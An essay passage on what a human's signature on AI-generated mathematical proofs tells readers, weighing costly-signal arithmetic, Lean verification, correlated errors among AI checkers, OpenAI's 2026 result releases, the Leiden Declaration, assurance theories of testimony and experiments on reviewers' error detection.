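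The first failure can contribute to the second. Klowden and Tao write that mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", their impression of how convincing it is before they check any individual step. As papers have grown longer, referees have relied more on smell, and they don't always check line by line except for the most important results. Weak human proofs tend to have enough superficial problems to make an experienced reader suspicious. If smell helped an endorser find errors, she will catch a smaller share of them in polished AI prose, even if she reads as carefully as before.

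### Better checks and private knowledge

An endorser with a poor way to check a claim could often get a better one, but the argument assumes she cannot. The expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model has no such option, and they suggest adding it in future work.

In mathematics, the obvious way for an endorser to check a claim is formal verification. With s close to 1 and an expected penalty of 5, it would be worth up to 0.7 to the mathematician in the example, while a personal reading that catches nothing would be worth nothing. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as already moving from the referee to the Lean compiler. Mathematicians have had a strong reason to want formal verification since October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems.

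Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. Klowden and Tao give the example of an AI system that lets the numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem be zero and produces a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a competent person may catch most errors in the statement and almost none in the proof. Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A biologist who doubts an AI-generated analysis may have to repeat the experiment, which can take more work than the endorsement justifies.

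The argument also assumes that the endorser has no other relevant knowledge that the reader lacks. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time on one kind of problem and 50% of the time on another, and produces equal numbers of proofs of each kind. The reader knows only the 70% average. The mathematician has worked with the system for months and can tell the two kinds apart. At an expected penalty of 5 she needs to be more than 80% sure, so she signs all the proofs of the first kind and none of the second. Her signature raises the reader's probability from 70% to 90%, even though she can't find an error in any of the proofs. The size of the stake matters, because at an expected penalty of 1.5 she would sign both kinds and the reader would be back at 70%.

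## The view that endorsers can vouch for the method that produced a claim

A mathematician who can't judge an AI system's proof still knows something about its source if she knows which kinds of problem the system gets right. Scientists routinely sign their names to results on this basis. A chemist who reports a measurement usually can't confirm the number by looking at the sample, but she knows when the instrument was last calibrated and what errors it tends to make.

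This suggests a reply to the objection that endorsers who can't find errors have nothing to tell the reader. They can stake their reputations on the reliability of a source, or on a check that another person or a machine has performed. It doesn't matter to the reader how an endorser signs true claims more often than false ones.

### Knowing how reliable the source is

An endorser may also know which of several systems produced a claim. Suppose half of all claims come from a system that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 50% of the time, and only the endorser knows which claims came from which system. A reader who knows nothing else should give any of these claims a 72.5% chance of being true.

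With the same benefit of 1 and expected penalty of 5 as before, she has to be at least 80% sure to sign, so she signs everything from the better system and nothing from the worse one. Her signature raises the reader's probability from 72.5% to 95%, even though she catches no errors herself. The likelihood ratio is about 7.2, compared with 5 when she caught 80% of errors.

This again depends on the size of the stake. She would sign claims from both systems if the expected penalty were below 2, and none if it were above 20.

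She needs evidence of how reliable the systems are. Suppose other people with a better way of checking have found no errors in a system's earlier proofs. Fourteen correct proofs in a row would be fairly good evidence that the system is right more than 80% of the time, because a system that was right exactly 80% of the time would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. If her expected penalty were 20, so that she had to be 95% sure, she would need 59 in a row by the same standard. Like any track record, this one may not hold if the next proofs are of a different kind or come from a new version of the system.

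The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how hard it can be to get a usable error rate. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that within days the company had withdrawn three of them for a sign error and revised fourteen. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but about half of the papers were unverified at release, so this mostly measures how much people had read. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker from a group of systems he presents as his own team's, found mistakes in each of eleven of the papers. A theorem can still hold despite a mistake in the paper, so eleven out of eleven isn't an error rate for theorems either.

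A reader who knew the source and its record could reach 95% confidence without the endorser. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks mathematicians to disclose the automated tools they use. Readers would then know part of what the endorser knows, but not what the tool tends to get wrong.

### Adding an AI checker

An endorser with no special knowledge of the source can still get help with checking. Suppose she catches 10% of errors by reading and uses an AI checker that catches 70%. If the two miss errors independently, both miss 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of them, so together they catch 73%. For a reader who initially gives the claim a 70% probability of being true, her signature raises that to 90%, compared with 72% if she relied only on her own reading.

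But suppose the checker cannot detect half of the errors and catches 70% of the rest, or 35% overall. Together, the two checks then miss 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of errors and catch about 42%. A claim that passes both has slightly less than an 80% chance of being true. At an expected penalty of 5, an endorser who knew about this limitation would refuse to sign, but only by a narrow margin.

An endorser who didn't know that the checker can't detect some kinds of errors, perhaps because she had seen it catch 70% of errors on a benchmark without those kinds, would sign thinking the claim was 90% likely to be right. Her stake makes her act on her beliefs about the checker, but it doesn't make them true. Running the checker again wouldn't help much, because even if it eventually found every error it can detect, the combined detection rate would never exceed 55%.

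The better AI models detected roughly 70% of invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *AdvancedMathBench* tested ten models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which experts had already graded. The models rejected between 38% and 74% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but also 21% of the valid ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 3. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected very few valid proofs but only 38% of the invalid ones, for a ratio of about 1.6.

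These figures are probably low for current systems on ordinary proofs, because developers have since released stronger models and Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that an AI verifier found hard to judge. But some of the correct rejections were partly luck. GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55% when the test also required sound reasons.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

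An AI checker's blind spot is most dangerous when the AI system that wrote the proof shares it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that language models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

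Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others' answers. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

The result is a reason to doubt that a second AI system provides an independent check, and the link with accuracy suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve. However, the models in the study are now old, and choosing the same wrong option on a test differs from overlooking the same gap in a proof.

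Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this costs. If two checkers miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both accept a false claim is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss the same error 9% of the time. In one of their comparisons, which used signals read from inside the models, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both checkers would miss about 17% of errors if they came from the same family and 14% if they didn't. Using different families therefore helps a little, but two checkers from the same family that each missed only 20% would do better, since both would miss only about 10%.

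Their data show much the same thing. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, and by another it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. (The claims were simple ones, such as that 61 is larger than 72.)

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

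Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. By Kohli's formula, a panel of such judges could never provide more than about 2.6 independent votes, however large it was.

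Changing the review procedure may help more than changing the model. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three leading AI systems found no error in twelve rounds of review. OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them, then found an error while running on an older model. This is a single case, and Liu has an interest in the system, but an endorser who says that three AI systems approved a proof is giving readers less assurance than it might seem.

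### What a formal proof leaves to people

In Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so it doesn't have a language model's blind spots. An endorser can therefore vouch for a proof she has never read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described doing this in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to Alexander Grothendieck's 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. Buzzard replied that he didn't read informal mathematics by AI and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later.

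He first looked through the 1,076 lines of code to make sure they wouldn't damage his computer. Then he confirmed that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it stated what his colleague claimed, and that the proof compiled. This took him less than five minutes, after which he knew the counterexample was right. His own reading would have been much weaker evidence, since days earlier he had missed a false statement in an AI-written account of related material.

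Buzzard knew what to look for in a Lean proof. Tao warned in February 2026 that a "Lean certificate" can be worthless if no Lean expert has supervised it, because the proof may rely on extra axioms or the formal statement may contain a subtle error. Buzzard had seen a more innocent version of this problem in May, when a company called Logical Intelligence asked him to look at its Lean version of OpenAI's solution to a geometry problem of Paul Erdős's. The file proved that the solution followed from a deep theorem of number theory, but it did not prove that theorem, whose proof takes over 100 pages. The full version came a month later and ran to 1.2 million lines.

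AI systems can help check whether formal statements match the originals, but not reliably enough to settle the question. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested this on formal statements that had drifted from the intended meaning, for instance by dropping a condition. An AI judge caught 63% of these statements, and Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, which tests what each statement implies, caught 90%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translates the Lean statement back into English and a second compares the result with the source. If both models misread a definition in the same way, the comparison will miss the error.

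Sometimes the original statement is too vague to compare anything with. When an AI system produced a Lean proof for one of Erdős's problems, the version on the Erdős problems website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem himself. A mathematician who knows the subject can make that judgment, which Lean can't.

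People also have to judge whether a result matters. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Liu does not count this version as the Millennium problem and considers it much easier and less interesting. He adds that critics questioned whether the Lean statement faithfully captured the informal one. Someone could be certain that the Lean proof compiles and still not know who is right on either question.

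A formal proof also doesn't show who had the ideas first. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that current AI systems for mathematics verify correctness but not novelty, and proposes an automated novelty check. For now, checking novelty mostly depends on specialists recognizing their own work.

### OpenAI's ten results

All of these limits came up in August 2026, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An unreleased version of its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten open problems. Its results included the first construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object whose existence had been in doubt, and better bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

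OpenAI wrote that presenting a fully AI-generated proof as human work would misrepresent its origin. It attributed the arguments to its system and said of the results, "we take responsibility for their correctness". This is almost purely a case of vouching for a method, since the people taking responsibility did not claim to have found the proofs.

The method was good, at least for correctness. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an account of the release by the software company noze, notes that the main files used only the three standard axioms and contained no gaps. It also notes that comparing the formal statements with the claims meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. However, the files listed their review status as "agent-reviewed". *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) stresses that the argument, the manuscript and the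 Lean certificate each address a different question, so somebody has to establish that they match.

The complaints that followed were about credit. Steve Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that the sphere-packing paper presented as new an idea that he and a coauthor had published in 2016. The sphere-packing paper did not cite theirs, which was the first result when he searched Google for the relevant terms. OpenAI had given no contact address for the work, and two weeks later he still had no reply.

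Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, objected to how OpenAI had described the non-sofic group, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but the key step in the non-sofic group problem combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these papers in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity.

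The theorem still impressed Andreas Thom, who cowrote the 2019 paper. According to Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026), he had been looking since then for a way to make the strategy work, and he admired the one Astra found.

OpenAI removed the sentence about a decade without progress. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. But under the *Leiden Declaration*, which OpenAI had mentioned respectfully in its announcement, authors are also responsible for complete and accurate citations. OpenAI had explicitly taken responsibility for correctness, which Lean already covered best, so its promise added little where readers most needed assurance.

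### Responsibility without authorship

Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the declaration, objected to the arrangement itself. In *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in Silicon Reckoner, he argues that the arrangement contradicts the declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans, and the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science. The association requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility, and it doesn't allow collective authorship. Harris quotes another person who helped write the declaration, who called it "very clever and extremely political" to claim "all responsibility and no credit".

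Responsibility without credit could in principle be stronger evidence than ordinary authorship, because someone who gets little from signing needs to be very sure before doing so. If an employee's benefit were 0.1 and the expected penalty were still 5, she would have to be 98% sure, compared with 80% when the benefit was 1. A named mathematician who accepted blame for any error in a proof but got no praise for discovering the proof would give readers quite a strong signal, provided she had a good way to check it.

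By contrast, the "we" in OpenAI's statement commits the company but doesn't identify which employee would suffer for an error. OpenAI also still benefits if its model impresses people, whoever the manuscripts list as author.

### Whether a company's stake works like a person's

A company can lose credibility, and it may respond by checking more. In October 2025 OpenAI circulated a claim that one of its models had solved ten open Erdős problems, and mathematicians challenged it within days, according to Martin Cid Magazine. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) listed ten Erdős problems for which the model had located solutions already in print. Before OpenAI announced a solution to another Erdős problem in May 2026, it sent the proof to outside mathematicians, nine of whom signed a companion paper explaining it. The costly-signal view would predict this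 extra checking, though it would be hard to prove that the earlier embarrassment was the reason for it.

A company with a larger stake isn't necessarily more careful, because it also has more to gain. A company with a benefit of 50 and an expected penalty of 100 has 20 times as much to lose as the mathematician who had to be 80% sure, but it only has to be 50% sure. Nobody has measured these quantities for OpenAI. The *Leiden Declaration* warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and Il Foglio points to the enormous investments that OpenAI has to justify.

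The penalty for a bad claim also falls differently on academics and companies. Miller observes that an academic who announces a stunning result while plagiarizing some of the details gets both the recognition and the embarrassment. In a company, one employee may write an exaggerated announcement while another, who prepared the manuscript carefully, has to face colleagues afterwards. Errors also matter less to a company that publishes in bulk. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers are barely noticeable, but three papers could be most of what a young mathematician has published.

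The greater difficulty for readers is that a company can put the same name on work it has checked in very different ways. Nine outside mathematicians had examined OpenAI's May result. The ten August results came with Lean proofs. The October papers listed only OpenAI as their author, and about half were unverified. For a reader who had adjusted their trust in OpenAI after May, that trust would have been a poor guide to an unverified October paper, and it would have been better to ask what checks the paper had passed.

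Yet an AI company is better placed than any outsider to vouch for its own system, because it sees the failures. Il Foglio complains that OpenAI did not say how many other problems Astra had attempted before August, and quotes the computer scientist Senén Barro's comparison with a lottery winner who mentions only the price of the winning ticket. For the October release, a figure of about 4,000 attempted problems is available. But an attempt that the system itself reports as a failure misleads nobody. Readers need to know how often a proof that the system presents as finished turns out to be wrong. If a company published this rate for each kind of problem, readers would have much less to infer from its name.

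## The view that a name supplies someone to answer for the claim

On the fourth view of endorsement, a name is useful mainly because the mathematician who signs becomes answerable for the proof. Readers benefit later, when somebody has a question or finds a mistake. Readers could learn from a published error rate how often an AI system's proofs go wrong, but they would still have no one to write to when one lemma in a particular proof looks false.

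Some philosophers go further and hold that taking responsibility for a claim is itself a reason to believe it. If they are right, a signature could support a claim even when the signer has no way of finding errors in it.

### Giving one's word

Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who openly tells people something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes the statement a reason to believe it. In his view, this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call his position the assurance view of testimony.

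*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust the speaker. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he ignores her, she can feel slighted, but not if he only overheard her telling someone else. Being told also gives him the right to ask for her reason, and to complain that she misled him if she has none.

A speaker can withdraw the invitation to trust them and still make the claim. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone corrects a companion about the history of the Liar Paradox, then tells the companion to look it up in Diogenes Laertius rather than take anyone's word for it. An author who publishes a Lean file and urges everyone to run it does much the same, and asks for much less trust than someone who signs several hundred pages of informal AI-written argument.

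The standard objection is that people can take responsibility for false claims. In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt says that Moran allows for this. On Moran's view, a speaker's word always gives some reason to believe, but it is a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care over the belief.

Schmitt doubts that a speaker's willingness to answer for a claim gives listeners the right kind of reason to trust her. By the time she gives her word, she has already been careful or careless, so she can't offer to be careful in return for their trust. She can only offer to take the consequences if she turns out to have been careless. But someone could make the same offer about a claim chosen by flipping a coin. A mathematician who signs every AI-written proof because she can't fault any of them is in a similar position, except that the proofs she signs are as reliable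 as the AI system that wrote them.

Schmitt also discusses a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl eavesdrops. Kate and Earl know equally well how reliable Ben is. Earl seems to have as good a reason as Kate to believe the story, although Ben gave his word only to her. If the story is false, Kate may have a special right to complain, but that right isn't evidence that the boss is having an affair.

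Hinchman replies to the worry about reliability that a listener doesn't need evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as she is. Similarly, people who remember eating cereal for breakfast can believe it without first checking how accurate their memory has been. If a listener did rely on the speaker's record, he would be treating her as a gauge and wouldn't need to trust her. However, Hinchman accepts that trust supports a belief only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence to the contrary that the listener ought to know about.

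This may be right about telling someone the time, but it doesn't help with the unreadable proof. By Hinchman's own condition, a reader who knows that the mathematician can't find the errors has evidence that should stop him from simply taking her word. In *Assurance and Warrant* (2014), Hinchman conceded that earlier versions of the view had not adequately explained how a listener's justification depends on the way the speaker addresses them, and tried to explain it.

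Schmitt does think an assurance is weak evidence, because being willing to take responsibility shows confidence, and people are more often confident of true things than of false ones. He adds that people who want others to accept their assurances have a motive to get things right before they speak. But this argument repeats the costly-signal view, and it fails for the same reason if confidence is unrelated to whether the proof is correct.

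### Research that no author can answer for

Scientists can produce many results only by trusting each other. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. None of them had all the evidence for the conclusion. Hardwig thought that either people can know things from evidence that only others have, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member.

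*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) argues that scientists' trust in their colleagues rests on character as well as competence. Penalties for misconduct can't replace that trust, because the people who check for misconduct have to be trustworthy too.

A physicist on such a paper who gets a question she can't answer can at least pass it to a colleague who can. Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg (2017), in *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research*, consider projects where even this may be impossible. In a large clinical trial, for example, people at many sites make small choices about method that affect which errors are likely. Nobody keeps track of all these choices, so there may be no one who can explain and defend the result as a whole.

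In their 2021 paper *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors*, Liam Kofi Bright and Haixin Dang question the more basic assumption that authors must stand behind their conclusions. They argue that science benefits when people develop and defend an idea before the evidence favours it, and that a rule against publishing conclusions one doubts would discourage this.

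If they are right, a reader can't infer from the name on a speculative paper that its author believes the conclusion, and the author may not be endorsing it in the relevant sense. The argument has less force for proofs. Mathematicians can call a claim a conjecture if they haven't proved it, so someone who signs a theorem is saying the proof works. In other sciences, it would be sensible to treat an author's name as firmer support for the data and methods than for the conclusion.

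### Whether an AI system can give its word

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that AI systems cannot yet make assertions. To assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, while one trained further for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

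In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes Butlin and Viebahn's account of what sanctions might involve. On this account, people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can give a chatbot negative feedback for false statements, and its developers can use that feedback to change it. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that losing credibility can't be bad for the chatbots they discuss, because those chatbots have no interests.

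Here a reputational stake is part of what it takes to make a claim at all, and it needn't be evidence that the claim is true. Equally, a system can be informative without asserting anything. If its proofs are right 95% of the time, they give a reader better reason for belief than the word of a professor who is right 70% of the time. (*Chatting with Bots* proposes a middle category and calls chatbots "proto-assertors".)

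People can also use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, much as a client speaks through a lawyer. Löhr thinks this idea fails for assistants that keep learning after someone buys them. If such an assistant wrongly tells its owner that the sun is shining, the company that sold it did not control the remark and could not have predicted it, and it would be odd for the owner to demand an apology from the company. There may be nobody to answer for what the assistant said.

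A scientific paper is an easier case. The mathematician may have had little control over what the system wrote, but she decides whether the finished text appears under her name. She can make its claims her own by signing, but signing doesn't give her the knowledge to defend them.

### Responsibility under the Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers, at Leiden University. A smaller group spent eight months on the text and published it on June 2, 2026. More than 2,600 people have signed it. One of their worries, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, was that AI-written proofs contain errors that are hard to spot.

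The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It also asks reviewers who use AI to disclose how they used it and to take responsibility for any significant recommendation. Authors should actively look for the sources behind an AI-assisted result and state in the paper if they can't attribute it satisfactorily.

The declaration says that having specific authors who take both credit and responsibility is the basis for judging mathematicians on merit, but it doesn't offer responsibility as evidence that a result is correct. To deal with errors, it suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, cross-checks between theory and computation, or outside review before submission. These measures could raise the detection rate, whereas naming a responsible author doesn't change it unless the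 author then acts.

### Signing only what one can explain

The declaration doesn't explicitly require authors to understand everything they sign. Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI* reports that Anna Morgan-Thomas, a professor of digital management at the University of Glasgow, proposed a stricter rule to a research summit in 2026. Under her proposal, authors should not put their names to a conclusion unless they can explain where it came from, examine its foundations and revise it in response to scrutiny. She considers a ban on AI hard to enforce, and thinks disclosure could become an empty ritual if nobody has to defend the claims.

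Tursunbayeva (2026), who sets out this test in *Beyond AI disclosure*, argues that no gain in efficiency justifies publishing a claim that no human can defend. Early-career geoscientists make a similar complaint in *The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). They write that authors who sign AI-generated claims without adequately understanding or verifying them lend credibility to "work they may be unable to defend".

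Morgan-Thomas's test would probably make signatures more informative, since people often discover a gap when they try to explain an argument. But it could also stop people from signing things that are certainly true. For example, nobody can reconstruct the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whether people pass the test depends on which claim they sign, though. Several could defend the claim that Lean accepts a proof of Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, because they ran the checks and know what the checks establish.

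The test also seems too strict for some ordinary mathematics. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, with nobody understanding the whole, and he called this "fine."

He has a point, as long as somebody understands each part. Suppose an error is equally likely to be in any of the 20 parts, and each author catches 80% of the errors in their own part and none elsewhere. One author working alone would catch only 4% of errors. If all 20 must be satisfied before the paper appears, together they catch 80%. Their joint endorsement then raises a reader's probability that the paper is right from 70% to 92%. If a quarter of errors instead arise where the parts meet, and nobody catches those, the probability rises only to 85%. Such errors resemble the problem that Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg describe.

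Twenty people who sign an AI-written paper that none of them can follow also fail to understand the whole, but they have no specialist to ask about any part. Buzzard's observation is an argument against requiring every author to understand everything, but it does not show that a paper needs no one who understands its parts.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, take a position between Buzzard's and Morgan-Thomas's. They hold that responsible authors must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference, and be ready to explain, defend, reconsider or withdraw the claim, but don't have to be able to reproduce every technical step. How much of the work an AI system did doesn't matter, as long as authors keep real control over the research and complete a suitable check before they present a claim as justified.

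In their notation, V = 1 means that a check was completed, and they stress that this doesn't guarantee truth. A reader deciding how far to trust the claim most needs the detection rate, which V = 1 leaves out.

The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, shows how authors can answer for work too large to follow in full. In 1976 mathematicians divided the problem into thousands of cases and wrote programs to check them. They could defend the division and the code, even though nobody was going to check every case by hand. Buzzard recalls that people were very upset about the proof, but the result is now in textbooks. Live Science attributes the change partly to a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997 and a formally verified one in 2005. Confidence grew as other people did more checking, which was possible because the original argument was open to inspection.

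### Answering for a proof without understanding it

If a mathematician who never catches errors signs an AI-written proof, her signature is no evidence that the proof is correct, but she can still be useful to readers afterwards.

If she kept her records, she can publish her prompts, the version of the AI system, the intermediate drafts and the results of any automated checks. Stoyanov and Ilieva recommend documenting the important steps of AI reasoning during the work, so people can examine them later.

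The same goes for data. Geoscientists use AI to pick out faint earthquake signals, and Zaccagnino and colleagues warn that it can miss real signals and report false ones. They suggest comparing its output with human-reviewed catalogues and inspecting the recordings in which it detected nothing. An author who can't explain why the system picked one signal over another can still release the recordings so that a seismologist can make these checks.

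The endorser can tell readers whether anybody has read chapter four and whether the system failed on earlier attempts. But if a reader asks why a lemma holds, she can only pass the question to an AI system, which the reader could have done without her. Readers get no answers if they can't reach anyone, as Steve Miller found when he complained about OpenAI's sphere-packing paper.

An endorser can also make corrections, up to a point. People can often recognise an error that they couldn't have found, so she may be able to withdraw the paper once somebody shows her the mistake. If she can't follow the objection, she can publish it alongside the paper and look for someone who can judge it. Repairing the proof is much harder. When a reviewer found a serious flaw in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles took another year to fix it. An endorser without his understanding would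 have to hand the problem back to the AI system, and she could check the repair no better than she could check the original proof.

An endorser who releases her records and answers questions can make a claim more credible to later readers. Suppose 100 proofs each have a 70% prior probability of being correct, so about 30 are false. If outsiders have only the finished text and expose 10% of the false proofs, 97 proofs survive and 72% of them are correct. If the endorser's openness helps them expose 50%, 85 survive and 82% are correct. Someone who reads a surviving proof years later therefore has more reason to believe it if its endorser was open.

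The improvement comes entirely from other people's ability to find errors. If nobody can find them, or nobody looks, a proof that has not been refuted is no more likely to be correct than it was when she signed it.

Openness is also risky for the endorser. In this example, it raises the probability that an error is exposed (q) from 10% to 50%. If she loses 10 from an exposed error (L) and gains 1 from signing, her expected penalty for an error rises from 1 to 5. The value to her of signing without checking falls from 0.7 to −0.5, so she would do better to refuse, or to sign and keep her records private.

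If colleagues were more lenient with people who had been open, and her loss fell to 3, signing openly would be worth 0.55 to her. She would still do better to keep her records private unless secrecy carried a heavier penalty. On the costly-signal view, this leniency would be a mistake if she could have checked the proof, because she might then not bother to check it. When an endorser can't find errors anyway, readers lose no evidence through leniency, and they get the records they need to look for errors themselves.

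## Can experts find the errors in AI-generated work?

An endorser who releases her records helps later readers only if some of them can recognise errors, and the value of her own signature depends on whether she can too. So far we have assumed a value for the detection rate s, and in the earlier example she would not check at any stake if s was below about 43%. Experiments with real reviewers have found detection rates both above and below that threshold.

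### What reviewers missed in papers by people

Medical journals tested their reviewers long before AI could write a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported in JAMA in 1998 that they had planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 of the BMJ's reviewers. The 221 who returned a review noticed two of the eight on average. Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with about 600 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors. Training some of them made little difference.

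A reviewer in these trials therefore had a 25–30% chance of noticing any given serious error. A paper with eight weaknesses was still likely to look weak, because 84% of the 1998 reviewers noticed at least one of them. But for a single fatal error, with s at 29%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so a reviewer's approval raises a reader's confidence from 70% to 77%.

Mathematicians also miss errors, including in their own papers. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, reports a search for counterexamples to statements in papers on arXiv, where authors post work before peer review. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had an error that was easy to fix. Among 137 papers from August and September, those figures fell to 1.5% and 16%. Gehrunger writes that many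 colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the fall, though the 1.5% is only two papers. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the authors had already caught.

Finding an error is often much harder than confirming one. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez, who had doubted the calculation for some time without finding the mistake, but could confirm it once the AI had described it.

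### Thirty specialists and 39 AI-written proofs

The most careful test of experts on AI-written proofs is part of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report on ten such problems, each from a different area of mathematics and with a human proof of at most eight pages. In late May and early June 2026, they ran four AI systems on the problems for up to 24 hours each, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check each other's work, built by academic teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and jointly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus.

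A technical fault cost one system an answer, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages. Thirty specialists, whom the authors of the problems had suggested, met at Harvard for two days to grade them. Each solution had a random animal name in place of the system's and went to two or three referees. Editors then combined the reports into one verdict:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
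| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

A solution with a mathematical error could still get "minor revisions", but only if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix the error without anyone reviewing the fix. By that standard, 17 solutions passed and 22 failed.

Some of the failures were easy to spot. In five of the rejected solutions, the AI system wrote that its proof was incomplete. Two others tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. Another began with two inequalities whose sides could not scale in the same way, as a referee showed in one sentence.

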